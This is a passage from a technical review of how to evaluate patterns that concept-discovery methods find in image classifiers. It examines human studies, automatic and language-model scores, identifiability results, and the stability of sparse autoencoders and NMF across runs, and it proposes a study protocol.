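| Recognisable and given a name of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Name similarity, same pattern | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Name similarity, different patterns in a category | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The results for MCD show why it helps to ask people more than one kind of question. People said they recognised half of its patterns but could match fewer than a third of the regions. Grobrügge and colleagues say this is because MCD's patterns within a category look very alike, so each one seems familiar but people cannot tell them apart, and the names are consistent with this explanation.

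Both teams measured name similarity with GloVe, which gives each English word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The similarity of two names is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists even when they mean different things, so "left" and "right" would probably score high. Two names for parts of a police van will also be somewhat alike, whatever the patterns are, so a similarity score needs the comparison in the last row of the table. Names for the same pattern were more alike than names for different patterns by 0.21 for HU-MCD, 0.10 for ACE and 0.03 for MCD. Zhang and colleagues give no such comparison, so their score of 0.59 is hard to interpret.

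Forty-one people each answered five questions about HU-MCD's patterns, and 144 of the 205 answers (70.2%) were correct. That is plenty of answers for comparing methods, but Grobrügge and colleagues spread them over 100 different questions per method, so only about two people answered each question. The study therefore can't establish whether people understand any particular pattern.

### How ACE can score 99% and 43%

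The intruder test and the matching test measure different things, so the same patterns can score much higher on one than on the other without either result being wrong. As described earlier, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate patterns. Suppose a category has these three and two more, for a ship's hull and for sky. If an intruder question shows five pieces of wavy sea and a piece of hull, everyone will pick out the hull, so the patterns would score 100% on questions like this. In a matching question, someone who sees a highlighted piece of sea can rule out the hull and the sky but may have to guess among the three sea patterns. If each of the five patterns is the target equally often, that person scores 2/5 + 3/5 × 1/3, or 60%.

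The two studies differ in other ways too. ACE keeps only the segments nearest each cluster's centre, which suits an intruder test, while the matching test asked about a region in a separate test image. Grobrügge and colleagues drew their candidates at random from the ten most important patterns, but how the ACE study selected its patterns is unknown. They also tested ACE against their own method. Every human study described so far comes from a team testing a method it had invented, and teams tend to spend more time getting their own method to work. I expect this explains some of the gap between 99% and 43%, but no published comparison separates its effect from those of the other differences.

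Zhang and colleagues treat their k-means clusters as a stand-in for ACE, and the clusters scored 66.3% with the same network. But they clustered single positions of the feature map, while ACE clusters pieces of images, so the score is for a related method, not ACE itself.

### What exclusions do to the averages

Zhang et al. and Grobrügge et al. both removed participants whose matching accuracy was below 20%, the score expected from guessing among five patterns. Neither team reports how many participants it removed.

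The rule raises the average accuracy expected from guessing. Someone who guesses on all 15 questions gets three right on average, or 20%, but about 40% of such people would get two or fewer and drop out of the results. The remaining 60% would average four correct answers, or 27%. The 37.8% for PCA is therefore about 11 points better than guessing, rather than 18.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, each person saw only one method, so the rule removes more people from the groups that saw the worst patterns. If everyone in a group had a 35% chance of answering each question correctly, the rule would remove about 6% of them and raise the reported average to 36.5%. If the chance were 75%, it would remove almost nobody. The rule therefore makes the weak methods look slightly better and narrows the gap between methods.

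Removing people who clicked at random probably widens the gap between HU-MCD and MCD in the HU-MCD study, where each person saw all three methods. If one person in ten had clicked at random throughout and stayed in the data, HU-MCD's accuracy would have fallen from 70% to about 65%, but MCD's only from 31% to 30%, because attentive people did little better than chance on MCD.

Grobrügge and colleagues let participants choose up to three candidates, or none, but do not explain how they scored answers with more than one choice. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right pattern, someone who always picked three at random would average 60%, and a limit of 20% would not identify them as guessing.

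Some people with low scores were not paying attention, but others were trying hard and could not make sense of the patterns. A study of understandability needs to keep the people who tried. Attention checks, which Grobrügge and colleagues also used, can remove the inattentive people without removing the others.

### Splitting patterns and predicting the network

Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's sub-patterns, which come from an earlier layer, are easier to understand than the patterns they divide. With sub-patterns, accuracy in the intruder test rose from 70% to 75% for experts and from 61% to 67% for laypeople. Only the improvement for laypeople was statistically significant, and not by much (p = 0.043).

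Participants also saw a crop together with the original pattern and one of its sub-patterns, and chose which it fitted better. About three quarters of the answers in both groups favoured the sub-pattern. This result is much clearer than the intruder scores, but the test is also much easier, because a narrow group of similar crops will nearly always look closer to one of its own members than the wider group does, even if the network makes no such division. The intruder scores are the better guide, and they suggest a modest gain.

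None of these tests requires participants to know anything about the network's answers. In the matching test, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a prediction task, people predict which pattern a region belongs to, not which category the network will choose. Colin and colleagues (2021) designed a more demanding test, which Fel and colleagues applied to CRAFT and ACE. Participants study some images with the network's answers and an explanation of each answer. They then predict the network's answers for new images. The usefulness score is their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means the explanations made no difference.

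| Task | ACE | CRAFT, patterns only | CRAFT with location maps | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (a biased network) | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Leaves (hard for non-experts) | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox (difficult errors) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

When the network classified huskies and wolves, people without explanations predicted its output correctly 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people shown CRAFT's patterns and maps. This is the best evidence in these studies that people can learn something true about a network from discovered patterns. For the leaf images, CRAFT had almost no advantage over an ordinary heatmap.

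In the fox test, people did worse with explanations than without them. Those without explanations were right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had CRAFT and 47% for those who had ACE. There were two possible answers, so people with either method did about as well as they would have by guessing. Fel and colleagues conclude that no method yet beats having no explanation on this task. We can't tell from the scores whether the patterns were hard to recognise or whether people recognised them and drew the wrong conclusions.

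### Studies of newer methods

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) build a classifier whose category scores are exact sums of contributions from SAE patterns. They report that users found these patterns easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. Their network can trace a pattern back to individual pixels, while most methods show a crop or a blurry heatmap, so they also used control groups to test how the display affects people. In every study in this section, people see pictures made from a direction in latent space rather than the direction itself, so a low score may be due to the pictures.

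Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, also report better human interpretability than earlier methods. However, their method starts with a list of written attributes for each category, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to find them in the images. It drops attributes that rarely appear and computes a concept vector for each of the others. People should find these concepts easy to understand because each one starts with a description. The result gives no reason to expect the same of patterns found without names.

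### Scoring patterns without people

Testing a dictionary of 8,192 patterns with just one question per pattern and thirty answers per question would require almost 250,000 answers from people. Several teams have therefore looked for scores that a computer can calculate.

One approach is to measure whether a pattern responds to similar things across images. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do this with their C²-score, which uses a separate network, DINOv2, as the judge of similarity. For each image, they average DINOv2's description of the pixels, giving most weight to the pixels that activate the pattern. This gives one vector E for each image. The consistency of a pattern is then

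Σ S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J)), summed over all pairs of different images I and J,

where S(I) is the image's share of the pattern's total activation. They average this over all patterns and subtract the consistency of a random pattern. The score needs no labels, which helps with patterns that annotators never thought to mark, such as ships' masts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that it correlates with how interpretable users find the patterns.

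The formula gives lower scores to rare patterns, even when they are clear. If a pattern is equally active in just two images and they show exactly the same thing, its consistency is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An equally clear pattern spread over 100 images gets 0.99. DINOv2 may also rate images as similar when people see no similarity, so relying on it replaces the question of whether people understand the original network's patterns with the same question about DINOv2's.

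### Asking a language model to stand in for people

Chiaburu and colleagues, in September 2026, adapted a score from research on language models. A language model tries to name a pattern, and the score measures how well the name predicts when the pattern is active:

1. Train an SAE on patch vectors from a vision network.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each square.
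3. Take the ten images that activate a pattern most. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the pattern responds to.
4. Give a language model this explanation, along with the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

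A score of 1 is perfect. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score was about −0.01, as it should be.

The test covered 27 combinations of three kinds of SAE, three vision transformers and three image collections, with 200 patterns for each combination. The SAEs rebuilt the activations with an R² between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the average. The average understandability scores were far lower, from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction therefore does not ensure that a language model can explain the patterns.

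I doubt that these results show SAE patterns to be as opaque as the low scores suggest, because most of the SAEs were barely sparse:

| Kind of SAE | Patterns active per patch, out of 12,288 | Range of R² | Average understandability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.35 |

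Usually 8 to 64 patterns are active on a patch, and there is little reason to expect a pattern to be easy to name when thousands of others are active on the same patch. The matching pursuit SAEs come closest to that range and have the highest average, but sparsity can't fully explain the results, since TopK did worse than the least sparse kind.

The score also depends on the captions. Many of the generated explanations used generic words, and a caption can leave out the detail that a pattern responds to. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score is due to the patterns and how much is due to the captioning or language models.

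A small survey compared the language model's scores with people's. Participants saw two patterns, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water, and did the same explaining and predicting as the language model. The analysis included 16 of the 21 participants. Across 14 images, the language model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be anything from slight to very strong.

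The five people removed had given vague or missing explanations for both patterns, such as "I don't know". This is a clearer case of the exclusion problem, because those answers are evidence about whether the patterns are understandable. Both patterns were also easy to name, so the survey does not show what scores a confusing pattern would get. Even on these two, the participants averaged only 0.51 and 0.63, so 0.35 is not such a bad average for a whole set of patterns.

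### Automatic scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures of their SAEs, including reconstruction, sparsity and the language-model score. Only three of the 21 pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from the one expected in theory. The language-model score did not correlate strongly with any of the other six measures.

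One of the seven is the monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity among images that activate a pattern. For DINOv2 and a collection of bird photographs, this score was higher for the network's own channels than for the SAE's patterns (0.060 against 0.050). The language-model score was higher for the SAE's patterns (0.35 against 0.28), so whether the SAE seems to have helped depends on the choice of score.

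Some of this disagreement probably comes from the formula. The version Chiaburu and colleagues print takes every pair of images in the collection, multiplies their similarity by the pattern's activation in each, scaled from 0 to 1, and averages the results. If a perfectly consistent pattern is fully active in 1% of the images and inactive in the rest, only one pair in 10,000 contributes to the average, and the pattern scores about 0.0001. A pattern that is fully active in half of the images could score 0.25. The monosemanticity scores in this study are very low, with none above 0.11, but this may reflect how often the patterns are active more than how mixed they are.

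All the networks in this study are vision transformers, so its numbers do not apply to convolutional networks. The problems with the scores are still relevant, because the formulas use only activations and images.

### Checking patterns against labelled concepts

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of what counts as similar by using concepts that people have already labelled. The paper uses a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. For each concept, it looks for the SAE pattern whose presence across images best matches the labels.

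Klotz and colleagues measure how well a pattern matches a concept with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of images activating the pattern that show the concept) and recall (the share of images showing the concept that activate the pattern). For example, if 100 images show a striped breast and a pattern is active in 60 of them and in 20 other images, precision is 0.75 (60 of 80), recall is 0.6 (60 of 100) and F1 is 0.67. An SAE often splits one concept across patterns, so they also allow combinations of up to three. Adding a second pattern that is active only in 30 of the remaining 40 striped-breast images would raise F1 to 0.86. A large dictionary will contain some good matches by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

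A pattern may still match a concept only because it responds to other things that often appear with it. In COCO, the best pattern for "sports ball" was most active on images related to tennis, including one with no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes with an object removed. A pattern that represents spots should become more active when spots are added. Their perturbation score is the average change in activity of the patterns for the added concept minus the average change for those of the removed concept.

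Patterns matched to attributes that the edits should have left unchanged still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but 21% is enough to make the result for any single pattern less certain.

They then replaced the trained SAEs with untrained ones and with random activations, a simple check that every score of this kind ought to pass. Their matching score fell clearly, and their perturbation score fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, so it did not distinguish a trained SAE from random numbers.

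In many of their experiments, a larger dictionary matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edited images. For TopK SAEs on the birds, matches kept improving up to 2,048 patterns, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. They recommend moderate sizes, roughly 256 to 1,024 patterns in these experiments. Those numbers apply to SAEs trained on fairly small collections, with one vector per image from two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. I would therefore check larger dictionaries rather than rely on these particular sizes.

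This approach measures how well an SAE recovers a given list of concepts. Patterns that match recognisable concepts missing from the list don't raise the score, so a low score doesn't show that people would fail to understand the SAE's patterns.

### A protocol to run

The following test covers 50 items and needs about 60 people. It combines the better features of the studies above and adds controls they mostly lacked.

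1. **Choose the items by lot.** Pick six categories and draw five patterns at random from the ten most important in each, which gives 30. Do not replace the ones that look bad. Add two sets of five labelled concepts and two sets of five random directions in the same layer, displayed in the same way. The labelled concepts show how well people can do on this test, and the random directions show how often they find meaning in anything.

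2. **Separate the images.** Take the prototype images from one half of the data and all test regions from the other half. Draw some test regions from moderate activations as well as the strongest ones, and report the two groups separately.

3. **Ask for names first.** Show each item's prototype images alone and ask for a description in a few words, with "I can't tell" as an allowed answer. People who have already compared the patterns in a matching test will give different names.

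4. **Run the intruder test and then the matching test.** Take intruders from the other items in the same set of five. In the matching test, show a highlighted region with all five items and allow one choice, so that guessing gives 20%. Ask for a confidence rating, mainly to see how misleading it is.

5. **Get 30 answers for each item.** If each person sees five of the ten sets, 60 people are enough. With 30 answers, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is rough but usable. Someone who only wants to compare methods can manage with fewer answers per item and more items.

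6. **Decide on exclusions before collecting data.** Use attention checks that have nothing to do with the patterns, such as an instruction to choose the third option. Keep people who do badly and people who answer "I can't tell". Report how many people the checks removed and what the results would be with them included.

7. **Score each item.** Ask two people who have not seen the images to group the names by meaning, then record the share of participants who gave the commonest one, counting "I can't tell" as a separate answer. For matching, 12 or more correct answers out of 30 would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. That shows some understanding, but a pattern that people really understand should come close to the labelled concepts.

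8. **Look at the mistakes.** If people find the intruders in a pattern but match its regions to one particular neighbour, the two are probably near-duplicates, and merging them may solve the problem. If they match it well but name it differently, they may recognise something that has no common name, or may disagree about its extent, as with "person" and "face". A pattern that does no better than the random directions on any test needs a diagnosis before anyone uses it in an explanation.

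9. **Test the names on the network.** A name that everyone agrees on can still be wrong. For each named pattern, collect or generate pairs of images that differ only in the named property, and check by eye that nothing else has changed. If people called a pattern "tennis ball" and its activation stays the same when the ball disappears, the name describes the usual scene and not what activates the pattern.

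10. **Test predictions if people will rely on them.** Give half of a new group the named patterns and the other half only the network's answers, then ask both to predict its answers for new images. Include images that the network gets wrong, since the fox experiment suggests that explanations can do harm there.

When there are thousands of patterns, researchers can also use these 50 items to test an automatic score. They can calculate the score for all 50 and compare its ranking with the participants' matching accuracy. If the labelled concepts do not rank near the top and the random directions near the bottom, researchers should not use the score to choose which of the remaining patterns to show people.

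## When the discovery method produces a meaningless pattern

When people do no better with a pattern than with random directions, the first step is to check the discovery method for faults, because the method is much easier to test than the network. Ghorbani and colleagues list three places where ACE can fail: cutting up the images, clustering the pieces, and using distance between activations to measure visual similarity.

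### Segments, padding and image borders

ACE pads each segment with a grey value of 117.5, which becomes zero in Inception-V3's input. The network's filters still respond to the sharp edge where the segment meets the grey. Two segments that share only a tall, narrow outline can therefore have similar activations, and k-means may put them in one cluster.

When this fault occurs, the prototype images have similar outlines or similar amounts of grey, but different contents. A researcher can check for it by filling the outline of every segment in the cluster with a flat colour and passing these silhouettes through the network. If most of them land in the same cluster, the cluster reflects outlines. It also helps to replace the grey with a blurred copy of the real surroundings, after which a cluster of wheels should still hold together.

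In the CRAFT paper, Fel, Picard and colleagues attribute some of ACE's poorer results to padding and show the two methods side by side. For churches, CRAFT's patterns look like vaults, crosses and stained glass. But CRAFT also replaces clustering with factorisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

Padding can also mislead methods that use whole images. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros so that the filter window fits at the edges, and 24 of the 49 positions in a 7 by 7 grid lie on the border. A method can therefore return the edge of the picture as a pattern, with heatmaps that follow the border in unrelated photographs. Shifting a photograph's content by 32 pixels, or one grid position, tests for this. If the heatmap does not move, the pattern responds to the border.

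### Prototype images that hide the property

Sometimes a pattern is meaningful, but the pictures used to illustrate it don't make the meaning clear. Six photographs of yellow-headed birds may share a colour, a head shape, a pose and a leafy background, without showing which of these activates the pattern. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) make this objection to prototype images in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*. They also object to the main alternative, adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until it activates the pattern as strongly as possible. This tends to produce unnatural, repeating textures, and in their example it is hard to see that the pattern responds to a yellow head. Fel, Picard and colleagues found such images helpful, but they showed them next to real crops, which already suggest what the pattern responds to.

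Parekh and colleagues propose changing a pattern's activation to see how the picture changes. Their system, VisCoIN, learns a set of patterns along with a translator that converts the patterns' activations into the input of an existing image generator. For a picture of a bird, a user can raise one activation and have the generator redraw it. If the only change is that the bird's head turns yellow, the pattern's meaning is fairly clear.

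VisCoIN learns its own patterns, partly based on how well its generator can draw images from them, so someone with a puzzling NMF pattern would have to train a translator for it. The generator may also change several features at once if they usually occur together, such as the head and the beak. A useful check is to pass the redrawn image through the original network and see whether the pattern's activation rose while the others stayed about the same.

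Simple edits to the prototype images are often enough to identify what a pattern responds to. One can turn the images grey, blur them, rotate them or replace the background, and record the activation each time. If turning them grey removes most of the activation and blurring reduces it only a little, the pattern responds mainly to colour, whatever objects the photographs show.

### Layers where concepts have merged

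A classifier's last layer can only use weighted sums to separate categories, so training pushes images of one category towards similar activations. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, these activations all converge on one point. Fel, Picard and colleagues say this is why late layers blend different concepts within a category.

Suppose that a tyre produces the activation (4, 0) in an earlier layer and a police van's blue light produces (0, 4). The two are 90° apart. If a later layer turns them into (4, 3) and (3, 4), they are only 16° apart, and a method that looks for a small number of patterns will probably combine them into one, in which people see a mixture of tyres and lights.

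The method has probably merged several concepts into one pattern when the prototype images all belong to one category but share nothing more specific. Researchers can check this by taking the patches that score highest on the pattern and factorising their activations at an earlier layer, as CRAFT does. A factorisation into five parts always returns five parts, so the result needs a comparison. For a fair test, researchers can split an already understandable pattern in the same way and ask people to judge both sets of parts without knowing which is which.

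A merged pattern can still describe the last layer correctly. If tyres and lights arrive there as one blend, they affect the score in nearly the same way. The earlier layer then shows what went into the blend, but it does not show that the last layer treats the parts separately.

### Too few or too many patterns

With any discovery method, including clustering, using the wrong number of patterns can make them hard to name. Algorithms that set the number automatically don't remove the problem. Ghorbani and colleagues tried one, affinity propagation, but it typically returned 30 to 70 clusters per category, which then had to be merged in another step. They got better results from k-means with 25 clusters.

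A pattern may seem meaningless because the method was set to find too many or too few patterns. To check, one can run it again with half as many and with twice as many. If doubling the number splits the pattern into parts that people can name, the original number was too low. If halving it merges the pattern with a neighbouring one and people can name the result, the original number was too high. For near-duplicates, such as the three kinds of sea found by ACE, one can swap their directions when reconstructing the activations. If the network's predictions hardly change, merging the patterns loses little.

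### Different patterns that fit equally well

A method can avoid all these faults and still return the wrong patterns, because several sets may fit the activations equally well. Suppose that a layer has two channels and that three patches have the activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). NMF can rebuild them exactly from either of two pairs of directions:

| Patch | Scores on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Scores on (3, 1) and (1, 3) |
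|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

If the channels respond to roughness and greenness, the patches might be asphalt, grass, and a roadside that is half of each. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), the patterns are the properties "rough" and "green". With (3, 1) and (1, 3), they are the materials "asphalt" and "grass". Both descriptions make sense, and the three patches don't determine which pair should count as the concepts.

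Many other pairs also fit. The two directions in NMF must have no negative entries and must enclose all three patches between them. Any pair (1, a) and (b, 1) works if a and b are between 0 and 1/3. For example, (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 1) rebuild every patch exactly, but people don't look for "rough and slightly green". An algorithm can return such a pair simply because of where its search began.

Fidelity can't distinguish between the pairs, because they all rebuild the same activations and so give the same predictions. The explanation, however, depends on the pair. If a category's weights are (1, 0), "green" has an importance of 0 and "grass" has an importance of 1. Both numbers are correct, but an engineer who saw only the materials might conclude that the network uses greenness for this category.

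In the mouth-and-eyes example, NMF had only one answer because each concept appeared alone in some patch. Here too, adding patches of (4, 0) and (0, 4) would leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the only pair that fits. In photographs, many concepts rarely appear alone.

Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) may have several solutions and that their algorithm only finds a local optimum. They are reassured by the low variance between runs. Low variance suggests that the algorithm is stable, but it doesn't show that the solution is unique, since similar starting points can lead to the same pair of matrices every time.

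### Why the data alone can't settle it

A better algorithm would not remove the ambiguity. Locatello and colleagues proved this in 2019 for disentanglement, the search for a representation in which each number corresponds to one underlying factor of the images, such as an object's size. Without labels or further assumptions, no method can be guaranteed to find the true factors.

The argument is easiest to follow with two factors. Suppose that size and brightness vary independently, that both follow a bell curve, and that both have the same spread. Now define

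u = (size + brightness)/√2 and v = (size − brightness)/√2.

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. One program could draw images from size and brightness, and another could start from u and v, convert them to size and brightness, and then draw. Both programs would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so an algorithm given only the images cannot determine which pair is the real one.

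The argument also works for continuous factors that do not follow a bell curve. One can stretch the scale of each factor until its distribution is a bell curve, mix the factors as above, and then reverse the stretching. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and none leaves any factor separate.

The theorem is about learning a representation from images, but Fel, Lubana and colleagues point out that it makes no assumption about the kind of data, so it applies equally to an SAE that learns from activations. Discovery can still succeed, but that depends on whether the method's assumptions, such as sparsity or non-negativity, match the way the concepts combine.

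### When a method can recover the concepts

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out which assumptions are enough. They suppose that a set of underlying components generates the images and that the network's activations are a linear mixture of these components. A method identifies the components if it is certain to recover each one, apart from their order and scale. They consider four methods:

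| Method | What must be true of the components | What must be true of the network |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with different variances | It stores them in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, with at most one following a bell curve | It mixes them linearly and loses none |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Small changes to different components affect different pixels | As for ICA, and it ignores changes that no component could cause |
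| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Small changes to different components alter the image in perpendicular directions, and their relative strengths vary between images | As for DMA |

The impossibility result does not apply to ICA because ICA allows only linear mixing, which excludes the stretching step, and because it excludes components with bell-curve distributions, whose mixtures can look like the originals. DMA and IMA allow components that occur together. DMA calculates which pixels affect each direction's score, then searches for a set of directions whose scores depend on different pixels.

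Tests on artificial images agreed with the theory. In one set, three bars changed shade and a fourth moved, so each component affected its own pixels. DMA recovered the components perfectly, with a score of 1.00, and IMA scored 0.24 because the components' relative strengths never varied. In another set, where a single bar changed colour, width and position, IMA scored 1.00 and DMA scored 0.26.

Results were much weaker for a small convolutional classifier trained on rendered shapes. ICA scored 0.65 when the components were uncorrelated. When two of them were fairly strongly correlated, ICA fell to 0.31 and DMA did best, at only 0.39.

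Real images mostly do not meet the conditions. Concepts in photographs are rarely independent. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns are dark. A method that mixed "dark" with "pumpkin" would hide this mistake. Concepts also overlap in the pixels they affect. A bird's colour and outline affect many of the same pixels, and a change in lighting affects nearly all of them. Leemann and colleagues accept that most practical cases do not strictly satisfy the requirements of DMA or IMA. Their theorems also assume that the number of components equals the number of activation dimensions, which rules out superposition.

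The methods may still be useful when the conditions hold only roughly. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise birds, one of DMA's directions had white birds at one end and black birds at the other. But there is no list of true components for photographs of birds, so Leemann and colleagues had to judge the result against labelled attributes. Without labels, the best evidence is agreement between methods that make different assumptions. If NMF, ICA and an SAE all return a similar direction, that direction is less likely to result from any one method's constraints.

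### Different runs, different patterns

Rerunning a method is a direct way to find out how much its output depends on chance. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained each method four times on the same activations and changed only the random seed. They then paired the patterns from two runs one to one, in the way that made the average cosine between partners as high as possible. A value of 1 means that both runs found the same directions, and random directions would score roughly 0.1. With 2,000 patterns on DINOv2, they found:

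| Method | Variation explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

In one case, the second most important pattern for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run, where the closest direction had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Changing 5 or 10% of the training images caused similar instability. Paulo and Belrose reported this problem in another 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

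An average stability of about 0.5 doesn't establish that roughly half the patterns return and the other half are new, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret it. The average would be the same if every pattern had turned by 57°, which would be worse for a user because no pattern would be reliable. It is better to check the cosine for each pattern and compare the images that most strongly activate the pattern and its match.

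Their archetypal SAE, which builds every direction from real activations, is far more stable. It defines each direction as a weighted average of cluster centres. The relaxed version in the table lets each direction move slightly away from this average, which brings the model's reconstruction close to that of a TopK SAE. In the published code, each direction starts at one of the centres. If different runs share the same centres, some of the stability comes from this common starting point.

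Stability also doesn't prove that patterns are correct. A method that always returned the network's channels would get a perfect stability score of 1. Instability is more informative, because a pattern that disappears when the random seed changes is a poor basis for any claim about the network.

### Comparing with random patterns

Good scores mean little if random patterns get them too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point combined about 20 of them. The researchers gave four kinds of sparse autoencoder the correct number of patterns and sparsity.

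When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This supports the earlier concern that an SAE may never learn a rare pattern such as a photographer's watermark.

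Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on language models with some of the weights fixed at random values. For one common kind of SAE on one layer, the results were:

| SAE | Variation explained | Detecting labelled concepts | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
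| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection score is the accuracy of the best single pattern, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether editing the patterns can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. In an automatic test of how well plain language describes the patterns, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with nearly random directions scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

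Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs, because no single random version does so on every measure. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, detected concepts better in 21 and edited facts better in 20.

The nearly random directions are also less random than they sound. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37°. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These SAEs could have learned a good deal within that limit.

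The experiments still show that decent scores are weak evidence for real features. The only test on images compared trained and random SAEs for CLIP, a vision transformer, by looking at the images that activated each pattern. Some trained patterns were clearer in two of the four layers, but many were ambiguous in the other two. None of these studies ran the comparison on a convolutional network. Researchers could easily do so by training a second SAE of the same size with its directions fixed at random, mixing the two sets of prototype images, and asking people to name the patterns without knowing which SAE each came from.

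### Concepts that are not single directions

An apparently meaningless pattern may be a small part of a larger one. For example, the orientation of a curve is circular, so no single direction in activation space can represent it. Gorton's SAE patterns for InceptionV1 each responded to a limited range of orientations and covered the full circle only as a group.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study such curved structures, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent one:

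- **Capture:** a small group of patterns is active for every point on the curve, and their scores together give the position.
- **Shattering:** each pattern covers its own section, and two of them are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many patterns cover overlapping sections, with no small group that accounts for the whole curve.

In a language model, researchers found curved structures for properties such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly spread each structure across several patterns. Among the patterns for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Someone who saw only the examples 1973, 1983 and 1993 might think a last-digit pattern was a mistake.

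The equivalent in a photograph might be the direction of the light. The prototype images for a pattern that represents light from the upper left would show unrelated objects, and people might not see what the images had in common until they looked at the patterns for other directions.

Curves can also make an SAE look more unstable than it is. Suppose one run covers a circle with four patterns at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another uses 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Matched patterns then have a cosine of only 0.71, though both runs describe the same circle. With twelve evenly spaced patterns, the cosine would be at least about 0.97. Such shifts could explain some of the instability in TopK SAEs, but an average cosine of 0.54 would require very coarse coverage or more complicated shapes.

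One can find the other pieces by grouping patterns according to when they are active. Comparing their directions doesn't work well, because neighbouring sections of a curve may have quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues fit a model that estimates, for every pair of patterns, how much the activity of one raises or lowers the chance that the other is active, after accounting for the remaining patterns. A strong link of either sign suggests that the two patterns belong together. On three known structures, both this model and a simpler measure, how often one pattern is active when the other is, recovered the right groups. However, the test used only three patterns per structure, and Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training unreliable. For images, it is best to confirm a suspected curve by changing the property it seems to represent in small steps, such as by rotating a picture,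 and checking that the patterns become active in sequence.

### Patterns that interfere

Patterns with overlapping directions can affect one another's scores. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap alone is a poor measure of this, and multiply three quantities:

interference = overlap × share of inputs where both are active × average product of their scores there.

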